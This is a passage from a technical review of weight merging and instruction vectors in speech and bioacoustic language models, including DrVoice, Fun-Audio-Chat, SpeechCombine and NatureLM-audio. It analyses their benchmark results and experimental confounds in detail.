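2. High-rate tuning. They train the whole language model together with the encoder and adapter, while lowering the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.00001. A speech synthesiser produces the training speech from billions of text tokens, and they discard recordings whose words do not come out clearly enough.
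3. Merging. They interpolate between the tuned language model and the original one at w = 0.5.
4. Low-rate tuning. They train the merged model while lowering the rate from 0.00001 to 0.000001.
5. Preference training. They use direct preference optimisation, which takes pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs favour answers that cope with noisy speech, follow spoken instructions about emotion and style, show an understanding of the audio, or respond with empathy.

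The original text model has no speech head or speech-token embeddings. Chen and colleagues do not say how they handled these parts in step 3, but they presumably kept the trained values.

### Why training after the merge helps

After the merge, the adapter and the speech head no longer fit the language model as well. In the Llama experiment, merging was the last step, so no later training could correct this mismatch. Core-Cocktail follows the merge with a low-learning-rate stage that trains the parts together again on spoken examples. Any mismatch that harms speech raises the training error, so this stage corrects it.

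The danger is that further speech training brings the forgetting back. Write τ₁ for the change that high-rate tuning made to the language model and τ₂ for the change that low-rate tuning made after the merge. Before preference training, the weights are then

θ₀ + 0.5·τ₁ + τ₂

and the low learning rate keeps τ₂ small. With AdamW, the optimiser that Alibaba's researchers used for DrVoice, a weight usually moves by no more than about the learning rate at each step. The average rate is about 0.000055 in the high-rate stage and 0.0000055 in the low-rate stage. If both stages had the same number of steps, τ₂ would be roughly a tenth as large as τ₁. Even if every weight moved in the same direction as before, the model would end up about 60 percent of the way from the original to the high-rate model. Under the same quadratic approximation as before, it would have about 36 percent of the high-rate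 model's extra error on text, compared with 25 percent immediately after the merge.

This estimate is rough because Chen and colleagues do not report the number of steps in either stage. A long enough low-rate stage could undo much of the merge.

### DrVoice went all the way back to the original weights

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DrVoice*, introduced Core-Cocktail in a system with nearly the same architecture. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned text model. They give the same interpolation formula but set w to 0 to preserve as much of the text model's ability as possible. According to the formula, this setting returns every weight of the language model to its original value instead of averaging, which discards everything the model learned in the high-rate stage. Only the parts that the text model lacks, such as the adapter and the speech head, could keep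 what they had learned.

If Tan and colleagues did use this setting, their results weaken the argument for the high-rate stage. The restored language model learned to work with speech entirely at low learning rates, from 0.00002 down to 0.000002, and scored better than the high-rate model. The high-rate stage may still have helped by preparing the adapter and speech head.

The table gives results on VoiceBench, the collection of tests for voice assistants. The models gave all their answers in text. "General knowledge" refers to the collection's multiple-choice questions on that subject.

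| Model | Form of the questions | VoiceBench average | IFEval | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text model | Written | 81.9 | 65.5 | 70.0 |
| Original model tuned only on the text of the training data | Written | 81.8 | 68.8 | 70.0 |
| DrVoice after high-rate tuning | Spoken | 70.2 | 58.1 | 54.3 |
| DrVoice after the reset and low-rate tuning | Spoken | 74.7 | 59.8 | 61.6 |
| The same, with speech recognition data added | Spoken | 76.0 | 59.3 | 60.3 |

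Tan and colleagues treat the drop from 81.8 to 70.2 as damage from high-rate tuning, and the rise to 74.7 as evidence that Core-Cocktail repairs it. But the models with the higher scores read the questions, while DrVoice had to listen to them, so some of the gap must come from mishearing or difficulty using spoken input rather than forgetting. The 4.5-point rise could come from either the reset or the extra training. Tan and colleagues report no run of the low-rate stage without the reset, which would be needed to separate the two.

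The recovery was also uneven. Accuracy rose by more than 7 points on general knowledge but by less than 2 on spoken IFEval, and the refusal rate on AdvBench stayed at about 99 percent.

The choice of training data had a larger effect than the 4.5-point rise. Tan and colleagues applied the same procedure to three collections of text converted to speech, and the final average ranged from 66.9 with the weakest collection to 74.7 with the strongest. Poorly chosen text can also cause considerable forgetting without any speech. When they tuned the original text model separately on each of thirteen text datasets, its average on the written version of VoiceBench fell by 3 to 12 points, even at a low learning rate of 0.00001. The largest dataset caused the largest drop, and a filtered one about an eighth of its size caused the smallest.

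### A smaller model that was never merged

DrVoice-Small, which Tan and colleagues used for most of their other experiments, is the closest thing to a test without the merge. They started from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion weights, and trained it in a single stage at the high learning rates, with no merge or low-rate stage.

DrVoice-Small answered 75.3 percent of the written LLaMA-Questions correctly and 72.3 percent of the spoken ones. Tan and colleagues do not give the original model's score on these questions, so DrVoice-Small may have lost some text ability. But there was no collapse like the one in the Llama experiment.

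The most likely reason is that DrVoice's training data include written questions with written answers, one of the seven formats in which Tan and colleagues present conversations. This works much like replay, which prevented most of the loss in the Llama experiment. The separate speech head may help too, but when Tan and colleagues removed it from a version of DrVoice-Small, accuracy on purely written questions barely changed. The head mattered much more in the combined text-and-speech mode, where removing it cut accuracy on written answers to spoken questions from 38.3 to 21.7 percent.

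This makes it doubtful that merging is what protects these models from severe forgetting, though it might still recover a few points in a model that has kept most of its text ability. The same doubt applies to Fun-Audio-Chat, because its training data also contain text.

### Fun-Audio-Chat compared with other voice models

The next table compares the 8-billion-weight version of Fun-Audio-Chat with open models of similar size. OpenAudioBench consists of spoken questions with written answers, and UltraEval-Audio of spoken questions with spoken answers. The last column gives the percentage of words transcribed wrongly on LibriSpeech, first for its clearer recordings and then for its harder ones. Lower is better in that column only. The scores for DrVoice come from Tan and colleagues, and the rest come from Chen and colleagues.

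| Model | Spoken IFEval | OpenAudioBench | UltraEval-Audio | LibriSpeech word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun-Audio-Chat-8B | 78.5 | 76.6 | 59.6 | 1.7 / 4.1 |
| MiMo-Audio | 66.5 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 3.6 / 16.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 61.1 | 69.1 | 42.8 | 1.3 / 2.4 |
| DrVoice | 59.3 | 69.2 | 47.7 | – |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 54.5 | 64.5 | 48.7 | – |
| GLM-4-Voice | 52.8 | 57.7 | 42.4 | – |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 49.3 | 62.6 | 48.1 | – |
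| Step-Audio2-Mini | 38.0 | 60.7 | 46.9 | 1.3 / 2.9 |

Fun-Audio-Chat leads by 12 points on spoken instructions and by more than 7 on spoken questions with written answers. Its speech is also intelligible. On LLaMA-Questions, 78.3 percent of its spoken answers were correct, and a speech recogniser's transcripts of them differed from the model's own text in only 4.3 percent of words.

Fun-Audio-Chat is relatively weak at speech recognition. It makes more errors on LibriSpeech than Kimi-Audio or Step-Audio2-Mini, especially on the harder recordings. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it makes fewer errors than Kimi-Audio in both English and Mandarin but more than Step-Audio2-Mini. Moving a model partway back toward its text-only weights might well produce this pattern of strong language skills and somewhat weaker speech recognition, but other differences could also explain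 it. Fun-Audio-Chat's language model receives only five vectors per second of speech, while Kimi-Audio's receives 12.5. Unlike Fun-Audio-Chat, Kimi-Audio and Step-Audio2-Mini also had large-scale pre-training on audio and text.

Fun-Audio-Chat's lead in following instructions is equally hard to attribute to the merge, because the models in the table started from different text models and were trained on different data. Fun-Audio-Chat was trained on millions of hours of audio, some of it from Alibaba's own collections, and its preference training included examples of following spoken instructions.

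Comparing it with DrVoice is inconclusive, even though the two systems share a design and a training method. Spoken IFEval rose from 59.3 to 78.5 percent, and w rose from 0 to 0.5, but Alibaba's researchers also switched to a newer original model, used far more data and added preference training. The newer original model may have been better at following instructions. Chen and colleagues do not report how Qwen3-VL-8B scores on the same questions in writing, so it is unclear how much of its ability survived speech training.

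A direct test would run the low-rate stage twice, once from the merged weights and once from the unmerged high-rate weights, then compare both resulting models with the original on written questions. This would not have required very much compute for a model like DrVoice, whose two-stage training took about 45 hours on 64 graphics processors.

### Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime adds a text teacher

In *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime*, Bao, Chen and colleagues (2026) merge the models between audio pre-training and instruction tuning. They first connect a frozen speech encoder to a Qwen text model through an adapter, and train the adapter and the language model together on audio and text. They then continue training on higher-quality data covering more languages and tasks. Next, they "re-anchor" the result to the original text model by combining the language weights that the two models share. After the merge,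 they tune the combined model on a mixture of spoken and written instructions.

They call the merge "parameter reconciliation" and cite DrVoice and Fun-Audio-Chat for the method, but they do not give w, a formula, the layers involved or the learning rates. The merge could be an equal average, as in Fun-Audio-Chat, or a complete return to the original language weights, as in DrVoice.

The next stage also uses a text model to restore language ability, this time through distillation. The voice model receives a spoken question and begins generating an answer. A text model, the teacher, receives the same question in writing and the answer so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training moves the voice model's probabilities toward the teacher's. Because the voice model generates the answers itself, training corrects the mistakes it makes when responding to speech.

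A transcript leaves out tone of voice and background sounds, so a text-only teacher cannot help with these. Bao and colleagues therefore add a second source of guidance, a frozen copy of the voice model from the start of this stage, which receives the original audio. They later train specialist models for skills such as empathy and distil those into the main model too. They also use reinforcement learning to train the main model to complete tasks with software tools.

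The merge can disrupt less here than in Fun-Audio-Chat because the language model writes its answers as text, and a separate component turns them into speech. The merged layers never have to produce speech tokens, which was also true of SALMONN.

Bao and colleagues compare the new system mainly with its predecessor, Qwen-Audio-3.0-Realtime. The score rose from 52.4 to 53.9 on a written test of following instructions over several turns of conversation, and from 47.1 to 52.2 on a spoken test of the same kind. These results don't show how much text ability the merge restored, because Bao and colleagues give no score for the original text model or for the voice model just before the merge. They acknowledge that they would need controlled experiments, which they have not yet reported, to attribute any improvement to Core-Cocktail.

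## SpeechCombine: adding an instruction vector to a speech-trained base model

In *Unlocking Speech-Text Compositional Powers*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a base model on speech, then add the difference between the weights of the instruction-tuned and base versions of the same text model. They do no further training, whereas Alibaba's researchers continue training after merging a speech-tuned model with its original text model. Du and colleagues' system, SpeechCombine, answers spoken questions about as well as open voice models that had far more speech training, and it detects emphasised words much better. It is less clear how much text ability it keeps, because the model receives a transcript of whatever the user says and its best scores depend on a long passage of written reasoning before each answer. Du and colleagues also report no results on IFEval or on refusing harmful requests.

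### Adding two changes to one base model

The method needs three sets of weights: the base model (θ_base), its instruction-tuned version (θ_inst), and the base model after speech training (θ_speech). Two subtractions give a speech vector and an instruction vector:

τ_speech = θ_speech − θ_base

τ_inst = θ_inst − θ_base

SpeechCombine adds both to the base model:

merged = θ_base + w·τ_speech + τ_inst

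Du and colleagues write λ where this formula has w. They use Qwen3-8B, a text model with about 8 billion weights, and set w to 0.85. They always add the instruction vector at full strength.

For example, a weight might be 0.40 in the base model. Speech training raises it to 0.60, so its entry in the speech vector is +0.20. The same weight is 0.35 in the instruction-tuned model, so its entry in the instruction vector is −0.05. With the speech vector scaled by w = 0.85, the merged weight is 0.40 + 0.85 × 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.52.

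Since θ_base + τ_inst is simply θ_inst, the formula has a shorter form:

merged = θ_inst + w·τ_speech

For the example weight, this gives 0.35 + 0.17 = 0.52 again. *DKL* (Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues, 2026) derives the same identity for a method that adds knowledge from new documents to text models. The identity means that w has the same role here as in interpolation. At w = 0 the merged model is the instruction-tuned text model, and at w = 1 it includes the full speech change. The instruction-tuned model has not been trained on speech, so it has lost none of its abilities, but adding the speech vector could disturb them.

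Du and colleagues trained on speech through LoRA with a factor of 16, so for the matrices that LoRA adapts, w = 0.85 is equivalent to lowering the factor to 13.6. In the Llama speech experiment, Hsiao and colleagues lowered the same factor from 16 to 14 and recovered almost none of the lost abilities. The two reductions are nearly the same size, but Hsiao and colleagues started speech training from an instruction-tuned model, so the training had already damaged that model's abilities when they lowered the factor.

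### The debt to chat vectors

Du and colleagues took the idea from work on adapting models to new languages. In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out to make a Llama 2 model that could converse in Traditional Chinese. They trained the 13-billion-weight base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text, then added the difference in weights between Llama 2 Chat and the Llama 2 base model. GPT-4 scored each model's answers to 80 questions on a scale up to 10. The model with the added vector scored 7.03, against 6.13 for one fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese requests and replies. Using both the fine-tuning and the vector gave 7.37. Llama 2 Chat scored 6.46 after the same Chinese training and fine-tuning.

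They also tested safety, with 200 prompts in each of seven categories and GPT-3.5 as the judge. Without the vector, the fine-tuned Chinese model gave unsafe replies to 66.0 percent of the prompts about insults and 37.5 percent of those about crime. With the vector, the figures were 7.5 and 2.5 percent. The model that started from Llama 2 Chat came in between, at 13.0 and 14.5 percent. So adding the vector carried over much of Llama 2 Chat's safety training, and worked better than training Llama 2 Chat further.

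The strength of the vector mattered a great deal in some cases. For a second Chinese model without fine-tuning, halving the vector raised the share of unsafe replies about insults from 2.5 to 47.5 percent and lowered the score for general answers from 7.07 to 4.61. But at full strength the vector also brought back the tendency to answer in English. Only 20.9 percent of this model's replies to the safety prompts were in Chinese, compared with 99.9 percent at half strength. An instruction vector evidently transfers the original model's tendencies along with its skills, which could be a problem for a model meant to reply in speech.

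Later researchers applied the same sum to newer text models. In *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024) call the vector the *instruction residual*. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) presents adding such differences as a replacement for instruction training, with comparable results.

### Why speech training starts from the base model

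In the shorter formula, the result is the instruction-tuned model plus a speech change, so why not train the instruction-tuned model on speech and skip the subtraction?

Speech training of this kind teaches a model to continue a sequence of tokens. A base model already does that and has no instruction training to lose, so most of what it has to learn is about speech. An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer a request and then stop, and training on plain continuation encourages it to unlearn that behavior. Its task vector would then combine this forgetting with what it learned about speech, and no choice of w could separate the two. Bhushan and colleagues make a similar argument about text, since the base model was originally trained to predict the next token.

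Jindal and colleagues compared two ways of training Llama 3 8B on up to a billion tokens of recent news. Training the instruction-tuned model directly lowered its prompt-level accuracy on IFEval from 35.3 to 22.6 percent. Training the base model and then adding the instruction vector gave 37.5 percent, slightly above the original instruction-tuned model. This combined model did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the scoring also required answers in a set format. It scored 49.5 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for the original instruction-tuned model and 55.4 percent for the instruction-tuned model trained on news. With looser scoring, the combined model reached 73.2 percent and the instruction-tuned model trained on news reached 68.0 percent. The combined model seems to have kept its arithmetic ability but lost some of its ability to format answers as required.

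Adding two vectors works only if neither spoils the other's effect. Under the quadratic approximation used earlier, applying both changes has the effect of each one alone plus an interaction term,

w·τ_speechᵀ·H·τ_inst

where H is the matrix of the error's curvature. When this term is close to zero, the two skills simply add up. Lowering w shrinks it in proportion. Du and colleagues give much the same reason in words: a smaller w keeps the speech-trained model closer to the base model for which the instruction vector was made, but also leaves it knowing less about speech.

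Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the one direct comparison of the two starting points in a speech model, in *TASTE2*. They trained both the base and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 40,600 hours of English speech. They then added an instruction vector to the base version, keeping only the largest 30 percent of the vector's changes and halving those. Finally, they fine-tuned both versions on the same 143,507 dialogues. The version that started from the base model answered 56.3 percent of the spoken LLaMA-Questions correctly, and the version that started from the instruction-tuned model answered 53.0 percent. The instruction-tuned text model scored 57.3 percent in writing.

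That difference is ten questions out of 300, too few to be conclusive. The version built on the base model also gave more coherent replies after an interruption, with an average GPT-4o rating of 3.28 out of 5 against 2.86. It was worse at controlling emotion. Listeners rated its attempts to sound angry at 1.33 out of 5, against 3.33 for the version that started from the instruction-tuned model, although they heard only four prompts per emotion. Chen and colleagues cannot attribute either result to the merge alone, because the fine-tuning that followed could have altered both.

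Starting from the base model requires a published one, and Bhushan and colleagues note that most open models come only in instruction-tuned form. Developers must also choose the base model before speech training begins, because a speech-tuned model that started from an instruction-tuned one has no separate speech vector to extract.

### Captions, transcripts and prosody tokens

Du and colleagues trained the base model on about 30,000 hours of speech, mostly audiobooks, with smaller collections of acted emotional speech. They present each sentence in up to three parts.

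1. A caption describes in plain English how the speaker said the sentence. It may mention pitch, speed, emphasised words or emotion. Automatic tools extract these features, and a text model turns a random selection of them into a description.
2. The transcript gives the exact words.
3. The speech section repeats the words and adds five tokens to each, for its duration, median pitch, pitch range, pitch slope and energy. Further tokens give the lengths of the silences between words.

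The caption comes before the transcript in 30 percent of cases, after the speech section in another 30 percent, and is absent from the rest. The model learns to produce speech that fits a description when the caption comes first, and to describe speech when it comes last. Du and colleagues also cut the audiobooks into pieces of five to seven sentences and joined pieces from different books to train the model on changes of speaker.

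Prosody tokens record the pitch, timing and energy with which someone said a word, while the transcript supplies the word itself. This makes the sequences far shorter than those of ordinary speech tokens, but it leaves out the speaker's voice quality and accent. The language model also never has to work out words from sound, which is a large part of what other speech models learn.

Speech training made the model lose the ability to produce two markers that the instruction-tuned version relies on, one for the end of an answer and one for the end of its reasoning, and adding the instruction vector could not restore it. Du and colleagues solved this by scattering the markers through the training data. Bhushan and colleagues had a related problem with text, because some markers have very different embeddings in base and instruction-tuned models. They put the instruction-tuned model's embeddings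 into the base model before training it on new documents. With Mistral 7B, this raised accuracy from 73.1 to 79.3 percent on questions for which a document search had failed to find the right passage.

### How SpeechCombine produces an answer

When a user speaks, a separate speech recogniser transcribes the words and another program measures the prosody. The model receives the transcript and prosody tokens in the instruction-tuned text model's conversation format. It replies one sentence at a time, writing each sentence and then its prosody tokens. A speech synthesiser turns the result into sound.

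By default, SpeechCombine first writes a long passage of reasoning that the user does not hear. Qwen3-8B learned to do this during its instruction training, and the instruction vector transfers the ability to the merged model. But the merged model sometimes continues the text instead of reasoning about it, so Du and colleagues make every passage begin with "Okay", a common opening in Qwen's reasoning. They also prevent the model from ending the passage before 160 tokens.

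Du and colleagues also use rules called format forcing to keep the output in order. These rules prevent the model from choosing speech tokens while it is writing text or reasoning, and make it much more likely to start a speech section once it finishes a piece of text. Without them, the reasoning tends to break down into meaningless prosody tokens. With reasoning also switched off, removing format forcing barely affected answers about school science or emotional speech, but it cut the score for detecting emphasis from 53.1 to 27.7.

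### Results on questions and reasoning

Three comparison systems use the same Qwen3-8B models. The first transcribes the question and gives the text to the instruction-tuned model, which has had no speech training and so has lost no abilities to it. For the second, Du and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned model on the 30,000 hours of speech. For the third, they followed the conventional recipe of giving the base model the same speech training and then fine-tuning it on about 10,000 hours of spoken instructions and replies.

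OpenBookQA and MMSU are sets of spoken multiple-choice questions from VoiceBench, the first on school science and the second on a range of subjects. The other four tests come from URO-Bench and cover mathematics (GSM8K), truthfulness (TruthfulEval) and general reasoning (MLC and the harder MLCpro). All scores are percentages.

| System | OpenBookQA | MMSU | GSM8K | TruthfulEval | MLC | MLCpro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
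| Transcribe, then answer | 83.29 | 73.22 | 94.61 | 71.12 | 93.26 | 94.13 |
| Instruction-tuned model trained on speech | 78.46 | 68.21 | 87.05 | 42.11 | 85.31 | 88.27 |
| Base model trained on speech, then fine-tuned | 80.21 | 60.80 | 87.34 | 42.58 | 83.23 | 88.27 |
| SpeechCombine | 86.59 | 73.38 | 90.03 | 60.09 | 93.97 | 89.01 |

SpeechCombine beats both of the other speech-trained systems on all six tests, though by less than a point on MLCpro. It averages 82.2 percent, compared with 74.9 and 73.7 for the other two. It also beats the transcribe-then-answer system on three tests, but by less than a point on two of them. It trails that system by about 5 points on GSM8K and MLCpro and by 11 on TruthfulEval. SpeechCombine's average is almost 3 points lower than the transcribe-then-answer system's, though Du and colleagues describe the two as on a par.

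The comparison with the instruction-tuned model trained on speech does not isolate the effect of the starting model, because SpeechCombine uses only 85 percent of its weight change from speech training, while the other model apparently uses all of its own. Scaling the other model's change to 85 percent too, by interpolating with its weights from before speech training, would have shown how much of the 7-point difference in their averages comes from starting with the base model.

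SpeechCombine also ranks first or second on all of these tests among open voice models of similar size, including Fun-Audio-Chat, which had over a hundred times as much speech training. However, SpeechCombine was given a transcript, while the other models had to work from the recordings alone.

### Results on emphasis and emotion

In two tests, the model answers questions about how a person speaks, and in two it has to speak in a particular way itself. The scores for emphasis are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported words that are correct with the share of emphasised words that the model finds. The score for emotional speech reflects both how well a classifier recognises the emotion and how intelligible the words are. Higher scores are better on every test.

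| System | Understanding emotion | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion | Speaking with emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe, then answer | 55.42 | 19.91 | 5.06 | 16.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model trained on speech | 47.15 | 2.48 | 24.23 | 9.89 |
| Base model trained on speech, then fine-tuned | 48.90 | 2.61 | 24.23 | 20.67 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 74.74 | 28.76 | 39.30 | 22.91 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 52.41 | 16.98 | 48.13 | 26.55 |
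| GPT-4o Audio | 48.53 | 42.99 | 33.46 | 65.02 |
| SpeechCombine | 52.70 | 60.84 | 45.42 | 31.42 |

SpeechCombine's score for detecting emphasis is more than twice that of any open competitor. Du and colleagues call this an unseen task. The model had not been trained to answer this question, but it had been trained on much of the skill, because many captions in its thousands of hours of training speech followed a speech section and named the emphasised words. The instruction vector lets the model use that knowledge when someone asks.

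Even then, when asked which word a speaker emphasised, the model tends to ignore the prosody tokens and reason from the text about which word ought to be stressed. Du and colleagues therefore begin its reasoning with "Based on the prosody" in this test, which they acknowledge gives it a mild advantage over the other systems. This hint is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because SpeechCombine still scored 53.1 with the reasoning switched off, and so presumably without the hint.

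SpeechCombine did worse on emotion than the transcribe-then-answer system, which has no access to the speaker's tone. The words alone evidently reveal a good deal about the emotion in this test, and SpeechCombine gained nothing measurable from the prosody. Du and colleagues blame the training data, in which only about 100 hours had captions that mention emotion, compared with more than 15,000 hours for emphasis.

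### Changing the share of speech

Du and colleagues varied w without retraining, since each new value only requires recomputing the sum. They tested most of the written-style skills at lower values and most of the speech skills at higher ones.

| w | OpenBookQA | MLCpro | MMSU | Understanding emotion | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 89.89 | 90.10 | 77.78 | – | – | – |
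| 0.65 | 88.35 | 91.57 | 76.41 | – | – | – |
| 0.70 | 88.13 | 89.37 | 76.64 | – | – | – |
| 0.75 | 87.03 | 93.04 | 76.35 | – | – | – |
| 0.80 | 86.81 | 90.84 | 74.26 | 62.04 | 55.79 | 37.91 |
| 0.85 | 86.59 | 89.01 | 73.38 | 50.75 | 60.84 | 45.42 |
| 0.90 | – | – | – | 50.99 | 64.57 | 41.95 |
| 0.95 | – | – | – | 37.76 | 60.47 | 43.50 |
| 1.00 | – | – | – | 29.87 | 60.47 | 43.22 |

Accuracy on OpenBookQA falls from 89.89 percent at w = 0.60 to 86.81 at 0.80, and the MMSU score falls by a similar amount. MLCpro shows no clear trend. Emphasis detection improves from 55.79 at 0.80 to 64.57 at 0.90 and then drops back. Du and colleagues report that the model no longer recognises the speech sections in its input when w is below 0.60.

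Emotion understanding falls from 62.04 at w = 0.80 to 29.87 at w = 1, while the other speech skills improve. This is surprising, because adding more of the speech change should give the model more knowledge of speech. The drop would make sense if the model judges emotion mainly from the words, since the score would then depend on the text model's abilities, which weaken as the speech vector grows. Du and colleagues recommend values of w between 0.8 and 1 for speech tasks, but that advice would be poor for emotion understanding.

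Two details are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The score for understanding emotion at w = 0.85 is 50.75 in the sweep but 52.70 in the main results. For emphasis, the precision, recall and F1 at w = 0.95 all match those at w = 1.00 to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

### What each part contributes

In a further set of experiments, Du and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time.

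| Version | OpenBookQA | Detecting emphasis | Speaking with emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86.59 | 60.84 | 45.42 |
| No long reasoning | 64.83 | 53.14 | 36.37 |
| No captions in training | 84.83 | 0.39 | 27.18 |
| No transcripts in training | 83.95 | 0.40 | 35.69 |
| No instruction vector, examples in the prompt instead | 71.68 | 40.38 | 15.34 |

Removing either the captions or the transcripts from training barely affects answers about science but seems to destroy the model's ability to detect emphasis. However, the two near-zero emphasis scores might have been reported as fractions in a column of percentages, in which case the loss would be about a third. Either way, captions matter for both speech skills.

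The last row shows the speech-trained base model without the instruction vector, given a few worked examples before each question. It does much worse than the complete system on every test, but on OpenBookQA it scores 7 points higher than SpeechCombine does without long reasoning. The vector therefore seems to help with plain multiple-choice questions mainly by making reasoning possible.

SpeechCombine also works with other text models, but its scores are lower. It scored 72.52 percent on OpenBookQA and 32.32 on detecting emphasis when built on Olmo-3-7B-Think, and 62.85 and 33.02 when built on Llama-3.1-8B. Emotional speech suffered most with Olmo, at 21.35, because training on the prosody tokens did not converge properly. Du and colleagues attribute the lower scores to weaker text models, but they don't report how those text models do on the same questions, so readers cannot tell how much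 ability either one lost. Llama 3.1 has no long-reasoning mode, and its OpenBookQA score is close to Qwen's with reasoning switched off.

### Has the text ability survived?

Du and colleagues conclude that their method preserves the text model's abilities and transfers them to speech. The main evidence is the comparison with the transcribe-then-answer system. Whether both systems reasoned at length before answering matters for this comparison. SpeechCombine did, but Du and colleagues do not say whether the text model did.

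If the text model used reasoning to score 83.29 on OpenBookQA, the comparison is fair and SpeechCombine is 3 points ahead. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with SpeechCombine's score without reasoning, 64.83, which is 18 points lower than the text model's.

The text model in the transcribe-then-answer system was probably tested under worse conditions than SpeechCombine. At w = 0 the merged model would be exactly that text model, so as w falls the two should give similar answers to the same transcript. Yet in the sweep, the merged model scored 89.89 percent on OpenBookQA at w = 0.60 and was still improving as w fell, while the text model scored 83.29 percent. There is no good reason why part of a speech vector should make a model better at school science. The text model may have answered without reasoning, or without the extra instructions about answer format that Du and colleagues wrote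 for SpeechCombine after finding that some tests reject correct answers in an unexpected form. Under equal conditions, the text model might well have scored about 90 percent, and SpeechCombine at w = 0.85 would then have scored a few points lower than it instead of three points higher.

A loss of that size would still be small compared with the collapse in the Llama speech experiment, but SpeechCombine's task is also easier. A transcript accompanies every spoken question, so the tests resemble text-to-text tests with some prosody tokens mixed in. The same is true of TASTE2, which also pairs a transcript with information about how the user's words sound. Results from both systems show that a text model can keep most of its knowledge while learning to handle prosody, but they provide little evidence about whether it could do so if it also had to recognise the words.

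The reasoning helps in a similar way. Format forcing restricts SpeechCombine to text while it reasons, so for at least 160 tokens it does what the original text model did. Without this reasoning, its OpenBookQA score drops by almost 22 points, which suggests that the merged model answers much less reliably when it has to reply to a mixed input immediately. Voice assistants often have to do this because users notice a long silence.

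Instruction following and safety remain untested, although VoiceBench includes tests of both. The chat-vector results make it plausible that some refusals carry over, since the instruction vector is added at full strength. But SpeechCombine falls furthest behind the text model on TruthfulEval, where good answers depend on careful replies as well as knowledge. The merged weights are available on Hugging Face as *SpeechCombine*, so other researchers can run the missing tests.

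## An animal-sound model merged with its text model

NatureLM-audio identifies animals in recordings and answers written questions about them. It has the same general design as speech models that listen but do not speak, and it lost some of its text model's ability to follow instructions when it was trained on sound. In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) interpolated the finished model with its original text model at values of w from 0 to 1. At about w = 0.7, accuracy on an instruction that the model had mostly stopped following rose from 6 to 45 percent for marine mammals and from 12 to 63 percent for birds. Merging can therefore restore some instruction following in an audio model without further training, although none of these tests involved human speech.

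### The instructions it stopped following

The Earth Species Project, a non-profit that uses machine learning to study animal communication, developed NatureLM-audio, a model for bioacoustics (the study of how animals make and use sound). An encoder and an adapter feed recordings to the instruction-tuned text model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The developers tuned the text model with LoRA for about two million steps on recordings paired with text. Most recordings were of animals, and the rest were of music and human sounds. According to the project's page *NatureLM-audio*, the model can name species, classify calls and life stages, describe recordings and count individuals.

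Marincione and colleagues tried three prompts on two collections of recordings, one of marine mammals and one of birds. The first was "What is the common name for the focal species in the audio?", where the focal species is the main animal in the recording. The second used the same wording to ask for the scientific name. Both resemble prompts from the model's training, and the model answered them correctly 60 to 80 percent of the time. The third prompt asked the model to identify the species and "provide its scientific name, followed by a colon and its common name". Accuracy was then 6 percent for marine mammals and 12 percent for birds.

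The wrong answers suggest that the model could still identify the animals. Given a recording of a walrus, it gave the correct common and scientific names when asked for each separately. When asked for both together, it gave the scientific name and then began to describe male courtship, perhaps because its training had included many captions. For a Fraser's dolphin, it gave only the scientific name.

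The exact wording of the prompt also mattered in a task the model wasn't trained on, judging whether a recording contained one zebra finch or several. The model scored 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, when given the developers' own prompt, which ends by asking for the answer "One" or "More". When Marincione and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, or asked how many birds there were, accuracy fell to 52 percent. They conclude that the model's apparent success at this task may come partly from a bias toward one wording. They give no results for merged models on these prompts.

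### Results across the range of w

The LoRA update contains the whole change to NatureLM-audio's text model, so Marincione and colleagues could interpolate by rescaling it. The encoder and adapter kept their trained values. One GPU was enough for all the experiments, because trying a new value of w requires only running the model again.

Accuracy on the combined prompt rose as w fell from 1 to about 0.7, then dropped sharply once w went below 0.5, as the model lost its knowledge of animal sounds. At w = 0, the model had lost most of its skill in bioacoustics.

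Accuracy on the two single-name prompts fell steadily as w decreased, so the model lost some of its trained skill with each step toward the text model. Marincione and colleagues describe the loss at intermediate values of w as minimal, but they show it only in graphs, without giving numbers.

The peak occurs because a correct answer to the combined prompt requires both identifying the animal and giving its names in the requested form. As w falls, the model gets worse at identifying animals and better at using the requested form. At w = 1 it could name 60 to 80 percent of the birds but answered the combined prompt correctly for only 12 percent, so it used the right form for roughly 15 to 20 percent of the birds it could name. At w = 0.7 it could name at most 80 percent and answered correctly for 63 percent, so it must have used the right form for close to 80 percent or more of those it could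 name. Most of the remaining errors on birds are therefore probably failures to identify the animal, which merging cannot be expected to fix.

This recovery is much larger than the one in the Llama speech experiment, even though both projects started from nearly the same text model. Hsiao and colleagues moved their model only slightly toward the original weights, and it had gained little skill at speech. NatureLM-audio was good at its trained tasks, and much of what it had lost was the ability to express its knowledge in an unfamiliar format.

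Merging also changed the style of the answers. At low values of w, the model often gave the name in a full sentence that began with words such as "The common name for the focal species in the audio is". The scoring method accepts only answers within a few characters of the expected one, so Marincione and colleagues removed these openings before scoring. Anyone who feeds the model's answers into other software would have to do the same.

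### Species absent from training

Marincione and colleagues tested the model on species it had never heard, using 425 recordings that cover 40 species names. None of these species belongs to a taxonomic family that appeared in training. The original version of this test lets a model answer with any name, but they listed all 40 names in the prompt and told the model to output exactly one. They argue that this is closer to fieldwork, where the location limits which species could be present.

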